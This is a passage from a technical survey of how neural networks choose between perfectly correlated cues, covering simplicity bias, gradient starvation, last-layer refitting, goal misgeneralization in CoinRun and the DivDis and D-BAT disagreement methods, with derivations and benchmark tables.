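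Living17 comes from *BREEDS* (2020), a benchmark that measures how well models handle subpopulations they have never seen, such as unexpected weather for a self-driving car. A new kind of weather is a new attribute value, which no sum of familiar groups can produce. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) instead studies new combinations of known concepts. It criticizes existing evaluations for testing weaker versions of the problem to keep the number of combinations manageable, proposes a common framework, and reports results from more than 5,000 vision models.

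Several later methods use the same arithmetic to construct the missing group. *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) builds a visual reference for an unseen pair, such as a familiar object in an unfamiliar state, by adding and subtracting the references of seen pairs. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) does this with hidden factors in an image generator. After training on $(0,0)$, $(a,0)$ and $(0,a)$, the model should be able to generate $(a,a)$.

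Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data*, tested the generative approach on CelebA without blond women. When asked for blond women, an ordinary diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, produced faces with features such as beards. A classifier trained on its images had a worst-group accuracy of 55.8%. Their method, CoInD, adds a penalty that pushes the effects of hair colour and sex to combine additively. With CoInD's images, worst-group accuracy rose to 80.7%, higher than CRM's 73.3%, but average accuracy was 84.1%, lower than CRM's 93.0%. The comparison is rough because Gaudi and colleagues copied CRM's figures from the original CRM paper and used a smaller network and smaller images for their own classifier.

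Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what a representation must look like for a linear classifier trained on it to handle every unseen combination. For two yes-or-no concepts, each of their training sets contains exactly three of the four groups. The classifier must get all four groups right and give the same probabilities whichever of these sets it was trained on. Under standard training, this is possible only if the representation is a sum of one part per concept and the parts vary in perpendicular directions. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three widely used families of image models, have this structure only partly, and the models that have more of it tend to do better on unseen combinations.

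## Which cue a network learns when two cues always agree

Compositional risk minimization cannot help under complete correlation, but ordinary training still produces a classifier. If every training waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, the classifier's answer for a waterbird on land depends on the network and on how the training algorithm searches for a solution. In experiments, networks mostly come to rely on whichever cue is easier to extract from the input.

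### Colour before shape

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues each predict the label perfectly. One set used simple drawn shapes with four cues (colour, shape, size and orientation), each with three values. Only three of the 81 possible combinations occurred in training, so images from the other 78 show which cue a network follows. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network that follows size labels a small blue triangle 1, one that follows shape labels it 2, and one that follows colour labels it 3.

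For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues calculated accuracy over all combinations of cue values, counting an answer as right if it matched that cue. A network that always follows colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues. They trained a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, ten times each. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored 33.3% for every other cue, while ResNet-20 also relied somewhat on size, then shape, then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on size instead.

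On photographs of faces with two labels, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single cue dominated as colour had. The networks perfectly classified faces like those in training, but none of the three cues fully accounted for their answers, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. The order is still worrying because, if age and ethnicity always agreed in the training photographs, a network meant to recognize age would tend to sort people by ethnicity.

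To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue is. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, cannot be computed in general, so they used a proxy. They trained ResNet-20 networks of different widths on one cue at a time and recorded how many parameters a network needed to get its training error below 1%. They also measured each cue's basin of attraction. They perturbed the weights of a network that followed the cue, trained it again on the fully correlated data, and checked how large the perturbation could be before the network switched to another cue.

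| Cue | Parameters needed | Order of reliance in ResNet-20 | Order of basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The proposed link between complexity and reliance comes from earlier theory, in which a network with randomly drawn weights computes a function $f$ with probability at most roughly $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is the function's complexity and $a>0$ and $b$ are constants. Simple functions therefore occupy much more of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to end in one of them. The parameter counts match the order of reliance exactly, but with only four cues, a random ordering would match one time in 24. Size and shape also swap order in the basin measurements.

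When colour and orientation were completely correlated in the training data, Scimeca and colleagues also found curves through weight space that connect a network following colour to one following orientation. Training loss stays close to zero along the whole curve, even where the network switches from one cue to the other.

### When the simple cue wins despite being worse

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions, and researchers often credit it for the good performance of large networks on new data. For artificial data, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if a classifier using only that feature needs fewer linear pieces to reach the best possible accuracy. In a linear feature, one class has positive values and the other negative, so one threshold separates them. In a 5-slab feature,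 the two classes alternate in five separate bands, and a classifier needs four pieces.

Shah and colleagues' main dataset had one linear feature and 49 more complex "5-slab" features, each sufficient to predict the label. To find out which ones a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's AUC from 1.0 (perfect ranking of the two classes) to 0.5 (chance). Shuffling all 49 5-slab features at once did not change the AUC, and the result was the same with 249 of them. When the linear feature was missing, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they could learn the 5-slab features.

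The paper also proves a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and data with $d$ coordinates, of which one is linear, one is a 3-slab and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab, which have hardly moved from their random starting values.

Each image in a second dataset showed a handwritten digit above a vehicle, always a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks, including GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicles had no effect on their outputs. Yet GoogLeNet could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

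A network can rely on a simpler cue even when a more complex one predicts the labels better. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, and paired it with 7-slab features that could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had presumably memorized many of the noisy examples instead of learning the 7-slab features that would have predicted their labels.

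Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found the same trade-off with a different kind of difficulty in *What shapes feature representations?*. Their inputs were 32-digit binary strings. The first half carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the second half carried a hard one that required an exclusive-or computation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. A five-layer network used the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor, but relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. The network had only 256 training examples, which may have made the hard feature especially difficult to learn.

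These results also matter for near-violations, because a few examples that contradict the simple cue may not be enough to stop the network from relying on it. It is less clear how far the results apply to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

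### How one cue starves the other

Simplicity bias describes the outcome. Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for it, and a model with two weights is enough to show how it works. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let two cues always agree with it, the first with the value $3y$ and the second with the value $y$. The model's score is $3y\,w_1+y\,w_2$. Multiplying by $y$ gives the margin, $m=3w_1+w_2$, which is large when the model is confidently right. The usual cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and a small step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

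$$\Delta w_1 = 3g,\qquad \Delta w_2 = g,\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The updates to both weights share the factor $g$, which measures how much error is left to correct. When both weights are zero, $g$ is 0.5. By the time the margin reaches 5, $g$ is about 0.007, 75 times smaller, and learning has almost stopped. The first weight has grown three times as fast as the second, so $w_1=1.5$ and $w_2=0.5$. The first cue contributes 4.5 to the margin and the second only 0.5. If the second cue had been the only one, its weight would have kept growing until that cue supplied the whole margin of 5. On a test image where the cues disagree, the first outweighs the second by 4, and the model assigns 98% probability to the label that the first cue indicates.

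*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks, with two partly coupled features of unequal strength. It also shows the effect in an experiment with two classes of points in a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After a slight shift of the points left a gap of only 0.1 between the classes along the horizontal axis, the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not change this.

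Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat y\rVert^2$. This keeps gradients from vanishing when one feature makes the network extremely confident. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. On a set of coloured digits where colour usually indicated the opposite label in the test, it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. But both training sets contain examples that contradict the correlation, and Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the coloured digits with access to the test environment.

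The penalty does not indicate which feature is the right one. When the coloured digits were blank, so that only colour remained, networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the misleading colour. Spectral decoupling helped by making the network learn the digit's shape as well. It would not have this effect in the two-weight model, because the penalty depends only on the score. Every update still changes the weights in a ratio of three to one, and the first cue still contributes nine times as much as the second. Real cues vary from image to image, which gives the method a way to separate them, but under complete correlation the network's answer on images where the cues conflict would still depend on their relative strength.

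### What the output uses and what the representation keeps

A network may base its answers on colour and still contain information about shape. The shuffling tests of Shah and colleagues show only which cue the network uses to answer. To test whether it also contains information about shape, researchers freeze the trained network and fit a linear classifier, or decoder, to its internal activations. If the decoder can predict the shape, the activations contain that information.

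Hermann and Lampinen tested which of two cues a network learns, using 100,000 generated images covering ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In an untrained network, a decoder could recover colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on labels that two of the features predicted perfectly. The order stayed the same after training, with colour much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture. In some layers, the less decodable of the two features was harder to decode than in the untrained network, so training had partly erased a feature that predicted every label correctly.

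Developers can use this result to predict, before training anything, which cue a network is likely to rely on. The result also suggests that a network does not always learn the other cue as a fallback.

Kirichenko and colleagues are more optimistic about how much the network learns about the core feature. Their method, deep feature reweighting, trains a network by ERM as usual and then refits only its last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. If accuracy on the rare or missing groups rises sharply, the earlier layers must have contained usable information about the core feature. In one test, the core feature was the digit, grouped into five classes, and each class had its own colour in training.

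| Share of digits in their class's colour | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on digits with no link to colour reached 94.5%. So even under complete correlation, when the output followed colour and was wrong for every example in some groups, the network still held much of the information about the digit. Some of that information may have been present before training, as it was in Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, but the table doesn't include an untrained network for comparison.

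Kirichenko and colleagues ran a better control on the stacked pictures, which they used in three versions. The upper half was always a 0 or a 1, and the lower half, the core feature, was another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the two halves were completely correlated, ERM scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions. Refitting the last layer recovered the lower half well for digits and clothing but poorly for vehicles. The control was a network trained on the upper digits alone, which could not have learned anything about the lower half. After its last layer was refitted in the same way, it reached 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. The fully correlated network did clearly better only for digits, with 99%. For clothing and vehicles, general-purpose image features explain its results about as well as anything it learned about the lower half.

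The Waterbirds figures need similar caution. The network trained without a single contradicting example had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.4%, but it reached 94% accuracy when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. It had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. On the standard version of Waterbirds, fitting only the last layer on top of ImageNet features gave 88.7% accuracy on the worst group. The network may therefore have retained bird features it had learned from ImageNet, rather than learning them from the fully correlated data.

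Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training a network to predict the background with the bird as the nuisance. Accuracy in the worst group was 36.1%, and they conclude that the network relied on the bird. But under complete correlation, "waterbird" and "water" label the same images, so the two tasks have identical training data. When the bird and background conflict, an answer that is wrong for one task is right for the other. If the two training runs behaved alike, the network followed the background on about 62% of the images in one conflicting group and the bird on about 64% in the other. That looks more like a mixture of both cues than reliance on either one, and a rule close to the either-cue rule would produce it.

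Last-layer refitting is useful when a developer can collect a few examples of each missing group. Those examples are necessary because the decoder can learn to distinguish the cues only if it is trained on images where they disagree.

### A strength for each feature

If networks consistently prefer some cues over others, it should be possible to predict which of two cues a network will learn, even for a pair that nobody has tested. Researchers tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with 37 yes-or-no features of text. For one pair of features, all the training passages were either Spanish code or English prose. When the trained classifier then had to label Spanish prose and English code, it labeled them by language.

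They measured the result of a contest between features $A$ and $B$ as the average log-odds in favour of $A$'s answer over the two missing groups. Then they gave every feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that

$$\text{result}(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B.$$

Feature strengths are estimated from pairwise contests, much as chess ratings are estimated from games. To check the predictions, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time and estimated the strengths from the remaining pairs. The stronger feature won 92.4% of the held-out contests when they fine-tuned the whole model, and 96.5% when they trained only a linear probe on its activations. The two methods produced noticeably different rankings, so a feature's strength depends on the training method. Spelling words with numerals and writing in Spanish were among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among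 the weakest.

For probes, there is a simple reason why one number is enough. Suppose feature $A$ shifts the average activations by a vector $a$ and feature $B$ shifts them by $b$. In training the two always shift together, so a probe that separates the class averages points along $a+b$. For a passage where the features conflict, its score is proportional to

$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b)=\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2.$$

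The network relies more on the feature with the larger effect on the activations, in proportion to the square of that effect. In the two-weight model above, the contributions are likewise in the ratio $3^2$ to $1^2$.

The number has limits, since for some pairs the winning feature changed when the correlation was reversed. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every input.

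The same experiments also compared training data in which the two features always agreed with data in which only one group was empty. When passages from one of the two missing groups were added, labelled by the weaker feature, the model classified the remaining missing group correctly in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the other feature was much stronger, and in those cases it may have learned a counterpart of the either-cue rule.

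### CoinRun and minimax regret

Complete correlation can also affect what an agent learns to pursue. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the end, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same rewards. When Lauro Langosco and others moved the coin, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they headed for the end of the level and often passed the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

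The share of exceptions needed to prevent this varies from task to task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) notes that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough, and that this was the smallest share above zero that the earlier study had tried. The paper's own experiments used mazes and much smaller shares. In one maze, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels went wrong until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them. In another, where the cheese nearly always lay on a dish, exceptions in about 1% of levels were enough.

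Ordinary training maximizes average reward, which explains why rare exceptions can have so little influence. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 98% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns at least 0.98 on average, and training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the largest regret instead. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets, so the objective for a policy $\pi$ is

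$$\min_\pi\;\max_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big],$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward in level $\theta$. An adversary chooses the level. It can pick one where the cheese is far from the corner, and there the corner-seeking mouse has a regret close to 1. The paper proves that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward on every mixture of the available levels.

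Group DRO has a similar form, but takes the worst case only over groups with training examples. In the theorem here, the adversary can use any level that the simulator can build, including levels absent from the original training distribution. This assumption replaces the overlap condition.

Practical methods only approximate such an adversary. One of them, robust prioritized level replay, draws levels from the ordinary distribution and replays those with high regret. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When given the exact best score for each level, ACCEL performed well in all three test environments at every nonzero share of such exceptions tested, down to one level in 100,000. If the distribution contains no exceptions, replay cannot find any. ACCEL could still succeed,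 but only if its edits could create some by moving the cheese away from the corner.

The methods did worse when they had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results. In a task where the agent collected keys to open chests, ACCEL with these estimates did worse than ordinary training. The agent had rarely done well in the unusual levels, so the estimates of their regret were too low. The methods also assume that the reward is correct in those levels. If an adversary puts the cheese in a new place, the designer still has to reward the mouse for finding it there.

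## Training several classifiers that disagree: DivDis and D-BAT

When two cues always agree, ordinary training produces one classifier, which usually follows the easier cue. An alternative is to train several classifiers that fit the labels in different ways, then use a little extra information to choose between them. DivDis and D-BAT, two methods from 2022, do this using unlabelled images in which the cues conflict.

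### The set of near-optimal functions

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start from the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. They define the set of all models that perform equally well, or nearly so, on data like the training data. For a family of models $\mathcal F$, an average loss $L_p(f)$ on the training distribution and a small number $\varepsilon\ge0$, the ε-optimal set is

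$$\mathcal F^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal F:\;L_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

A training set of 500 men with moustaches and 500 women without them leaves two groups empty, men without moustaches and women with them. Any rule that labels the 1,000 examples correctly fits the data, however it labels the empty groups. Only four such rules give everyone in a group the same label. The face rule and the moustache rule disagree on both empty groups. The either-cue rule labels both groups "man", and a both-cues rule, which requires a male face and a moustache for "man", labels both "woman".

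A network can also treat faces within a group differently, so the real set of possible models is far larger. Lee and colleagues reduce it by comparing models only on unlabelled images from the target distribution, the data the classifier will have to handle. Two models that give the same answers on all these images count as one. But a hundred unlabelled faces from the empty groups still allow $2^{100}$ different sets of answers. A method that trains two or four models therefore relies on simplicity bias to make one of them useful.

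### DivDis step by step

DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", trains one network with several output layers, called heads.

1. The shared part of the network turns an image into a representation, and each head predicts the label from it.
2. Every head learns to predict the training labels, using the usual cross-entropy loss.
3. On the unlabelled target images, a second loss penalizes mutual information between the heads' predictions. It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's.
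4. An optional regularizer compares how often a head predicts each label on the target images with an expected share, such as the share in the training data. This discourages a head from giving all the target images the same label.
5. After training, a few labels or a person's judgement determine which head to keep.

Written out, steps 2 to 4 minimize

$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big),$$

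where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $i$ on a target image and $p(y)$ is the expected share of each label.

Suppose the unlabelled faces come equally from all four groups and the first head follows the moustache. The mutual information between the two heads' predictions is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, if the second head also follows the moustache, 0.22 if it learns the either-cue rule, and 0 if it learns the face rule. The loss therefore pushes the second head towards the face rule.

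Lee and colleagues designed their loss to push the classifiers toward independent answers rather than opposite ones, because a model and its exact opposite disagree on every image while relying on the same feature.

### Choosing a head

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ and uses labels for the top few. With two possible labels, two heads that disagree on an image can't both be wrong, so a single label can be enough. One label was enough on Shah and colleagues' stacked pictures of digits and vehicles, while choosing images at random took about 32.

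Lee and colleagues also prove a bound for random labels. With $N$ heads, and a gap of $\Delta$ between the error rates of the best two, the best head wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels. For two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points and 95% certainty, this comes to about 35. The bound is cautious. If one head is always right and the other is wrong on half of the target images, five random labels have a 97% chance of including an image that settles the matter.

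Disagreement between the heads is a better basis for choosing which images to label than the uncertainty of a single classifier. A network that has learned only the background may classify a waterbird on land with high confidence, so selecting uncertain images could miss the useful ones. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) reports that choosing examples to label by uncertainty fails when the data contain spurious correlations, and illustrates this with a simple two-feature problem.

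A person can also choose a head without target labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on. In the stacked pictures, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew the task was about vehicles could pick the right head. This works when the cues occupy different parts of the image, but a heat map would be less helpful for separating an object's colour from its shape.

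*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) gives more weight to the heads that best fit a few labelled target examples, instead of selecting only one head. It does not retrain the network.

### Results under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues altered standard benchmarks by keeping only the majority groups in the training data. In Waterbirds, for example, they kept only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They used the original validation images, without labels, as the target data. DivDis trained two heads and used 16 labels to choose between them.

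They compared it with ERM, group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round. Each table cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Altered dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.5 / 7.0 | 44.6 / 26.5 | 55.6 / 47.1 | 87.6 / 82.4 |
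| CelebA: open mouth, with lipstick as the nuisance | 70.9 / 57.0 | 71.4 / 51.2 | 71.6 / 59.3 | 90.8 / 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractive, with smiling as the nuisance | 73.1 / 41.1 | 78.7 / 59.8 | 71.6 / 61.3 | 79.5 / 68.5 |
| MultiNLI | 53.2 / 22.8 | 80.0 / 40.5 | 79.1 / 39.8 | 79.9 / 71.5 |

The other methods were bound to struggle. JTT needs training examples that contradict the correlation, and there are none. Lee and colleagues call the comparison naive for this reason, and DivDis also had unlabelled target images that the others did not use. (MultiNLI is a slightly different case, because the presence or absence of a negation can't determine which of three labels is right.)

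ERM's 7.0% on Waterbirds is surprisingly low next to the 38.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues measured. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues reran the altered benchmark in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) and found 30.1% for ERM and 70.5% for DivDis. DivDis still improves on ERM in these results, but by 40 points rather than 75.

DivDis had mixed results on two further CelebA tasks. With wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the nuisance, its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, below ERM's 71.9% and group DRO's 83.7%. ERM probably already relied mainly on the right cue in this task, so a second head could add little. With heavy makeup as the label and big lips as the nuisance, worst-group accuracy was 23.0% for ERM and 73.5% for DivDis.

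Lee and colleagues also tested how many target labels each approach needs. One baseline added the labelled minority images to ERM's training set, and the other used Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer refitting. On the altered Waterbirds and CelebA data, DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either baseline with 128, probably because choosing between two trained classifiers takes much less information than fitting one. However, the baselines did not have the unlabelled images, so the comparison shows only that DivDis needs fewer labels, not that it needs less data overall.

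DivDis has less of an advantage when the training data contain some contrary examples. On the original CelebA task, JTT reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst group and DivDis reached 55.0% when each method was tuned with group labels. Without group labels for tuning, JTT fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

DivDis also has trouble when there are many cues. In one test, each image was a collage of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. With four heads, DivDis found classifiers for handwritten digits (99.4% accuracy), house numbers (75.1%) and clothing (66.1%). Its best classifier for the fourth cue, a photograph of an object, was only 53.4% accurate, compared with 68.7% for a model trained specifically on that cue.

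### D-BAT and Theorem 3.1

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduces D-BAT ("diversity-by-disagreement training"), which trains separate networks one after the other. The first, $h_1$, comes from ordinary training. The second, $h_2$, must fit the same labels while disagreeing with $h_1$ on the unlabelled data.

Their argument for it starts from the error that $h_1$ will make on the target data, which nobody can measure without target labels. Suppose some function $h^*$ is optimal on both the training and the target data. Then $h^*$ is one of the functions in $\mathcal H_t^*$, the set that fits the training data best, and so

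$$L_{\text{target}}(h_1,h^*)\;\le\;\max_{h_2\in\mathcal H_t^*}L_{\text{target}}(h_1,h_2).$$

The right-hand side needs no target labels. It is the largest disagreement between $h_1$ and any other model that fits the training data, so searching for the $h_2$ that disagrees most with $h_1$ estimates how wrong $h_1$ could be.

In practice D-BAT adds a penalty for agreement to the training loss, with a weight $\alpha$. For two labels, the penalty on an unlabelled image is

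$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' label probabilities. If both models give "man" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

Theorem 3.1 covers the simplest case of complete correlation. Two binary features, $C$ and $S$, always equal the label $Y$ in training, and the first model has learned to follow $C$. The unlabelled data contain only the missing combinations, $(C,S)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, in equal numbers. The expected penalty for the second model is then

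$$\tfrac12\big[-\log P_2(Y{=}0\mid C{=}1,S{=}0)-\log P_2(Y{=}1\mid C{=}0,S{=}1)\big].$$

It reaches its minimum of zero when both probabilities are 1. The second model must therefore output the value of $S$ on these two combinations, and fitting the training data requires the same on the other two, so it predicts $S$ on all four. For example, the second model must use faces if the first uses moustaches.

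The proof requires unlabelled inputs that pair the features in new ways, which Pagliardini and colleagues call "counterfactual correlations". Without them, both probabilities drop out of the objective and the second model can copy the first.

In their experiments with complete correlation, they kept whichever of the two models scored better on validation data. One task used coloured digits, and two used images with a 0 or 1 stacked above the item to classify. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the easy cue was random.

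| Task | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled test-like images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit above a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit above a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

In the last column, the labelled coloured digits were 0 to 4 and the unlabelled ones were 5 to 9 in random colours (ERM scored 27.1% in that version). In the unlabelled stacked pictures, the lower halves came from other categories, such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. The unlabelled images therefore don't always have to come from the empty groups, as long as they break the link between the cues. But the gain on cars and trucks shrank from 23 points to 8.

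If unlabelled data from elsewhere are easy to tell apart from the training data, the second model can keep the first model's rule on the training images and reverse it on the unlabelled ones. This satisfies both parts of the loss without using a new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues list this as the method's main limitation. They had to vary $\alpha$ between 1 and $10^{-6}$ across experiments, partly because large networks find such solutions more easily.

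Disagreement is also useful when nobody can supply labels, because it shows where the training data don't determine the answer. In one experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on photographs from five categories and tested them on photographs from other categories. Ordinary ensembles often assigned their predictions a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7.

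*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) groups D-BAT with other methods that look for models that agree on one dataset and disagree on another. It shows that the losses commonly used for this can be inconsistent, meaning that minimizing them does not necessarily maximize disagreement.

### The mix of unlabelled data

Pagliardini and colleagues argued that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, because it is as high for two models with exactly opposite answers as for two identical models. Lee and colleagues had considered the same case and drawn the opposite conclusion. Benoit and colleagues showed that the better choice depends on the unlabelled data.

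They describe the data by a spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled examples on which the spurious rule is right. It is 1 when the correlation is complete, 0.5 when the data are balanced, and 0 when the correlation is completely reversed.

Benoit and colleagues' main example uses points in a square, much like Johansson and colleagues' example. The training points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, the true label depends on the horizontal coordinate, and the first model uses the vertical one. All the models are linear. To compare only the losses, they also trained the DivDis heads one after the other, as D-BAT does.

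| Unlabelled data | Second model from D-BAT | Second model from sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Inversely correlated | The true rule | A diagonal boundary that mixes both coordinates |
| Balanced | The reverse of the first model | The true rule |

So D-BAT succeeds only with inversely correlated data, and sequential DivDis only with balanced data. We can see why in the face example by assuming that the first model follows the moustache and comparing the four rules that fit the training data as candidates for the second. "Agreement" is the share of unlabelled faces on which the two models give the same answer, and "MI" is the mutual information.

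| Second rule | Agreement, balanced | MI, balanced | Agreement, empty groups only | MI, empty groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moustache | 100% | 0.69 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Face | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0.69 |
| Either cue | 75% | 0.22 | 50% | 0 |
| Both cues | 75% | 0.22 | 50% | 0 |

When the unlabelled faces come only from the empty groups, the face rule and the moustache rule give opposite labels on every image. The face rule then minimises D-BAT's loss, but its mutual information with the first model, which DivDis penalises, is as high as that of a copy. The DivDis penalty would be lowest for a rule that follows the face in half of these images and the moustache in the rest, which resembles the diagonal boundary.

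With balanced data, DivDis favours the face rule. D-BAT penalizes agreement on all the unlabelled faces, including the half that look just like the training faces. If the penalty is strong enough, the second model starts to contradict the training labels.

The effect is weaker in realistic settings. On the stacked digits and vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from each method's best ratio, and tuning the weight of the disagreement loss did not make up for it. But D-BAT's 73.3% on those pictures, in the experiments of Pagliardini and colleagues, came from balanced data. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label and sex as the nuisance, the differences were small:

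| Average accuracy on CelebA | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| Sequential DivDis | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

### Where the missing information comes from

DivDis and D-BAT both use information from outside the labelled groups, so neither is an exception to the affine-hull limit on what those groups can determine. The models learn to disagree on unlabelled images in which the cues conflict, and additional labels or a person's judgement then determine which model is right.

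For the altered Waterbirds data, DivDis took its unlabelled images from the balanced validation set, then used labels for 16 of them to choose between the classifiers. D-BAT also relied on labels, because it selected the better model in the artificial tasks using labelled validation data in which the easy cue was random. A developer whose unlabelled images come from the same source as the training images has neither balanced unlabelled images nor balanced labelled ones for choosing a classifier.

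With a spurious ratio of 1, the face rule and the moustache rule give the same answer on every available image, so training classifiers to disagree cannot separate the two rules. On the stacked pictures, Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis and D-BAT both fell to chance accuracy as the ratio approached 1.

Less is needed when only one group is empty, because clean-shaven men in the training data already rule out the moustache rule. Unlabelled women with moustaches could then separate the face rule from the either-cue rule, and correctly labelling one of these women would be enough to choose between the two.

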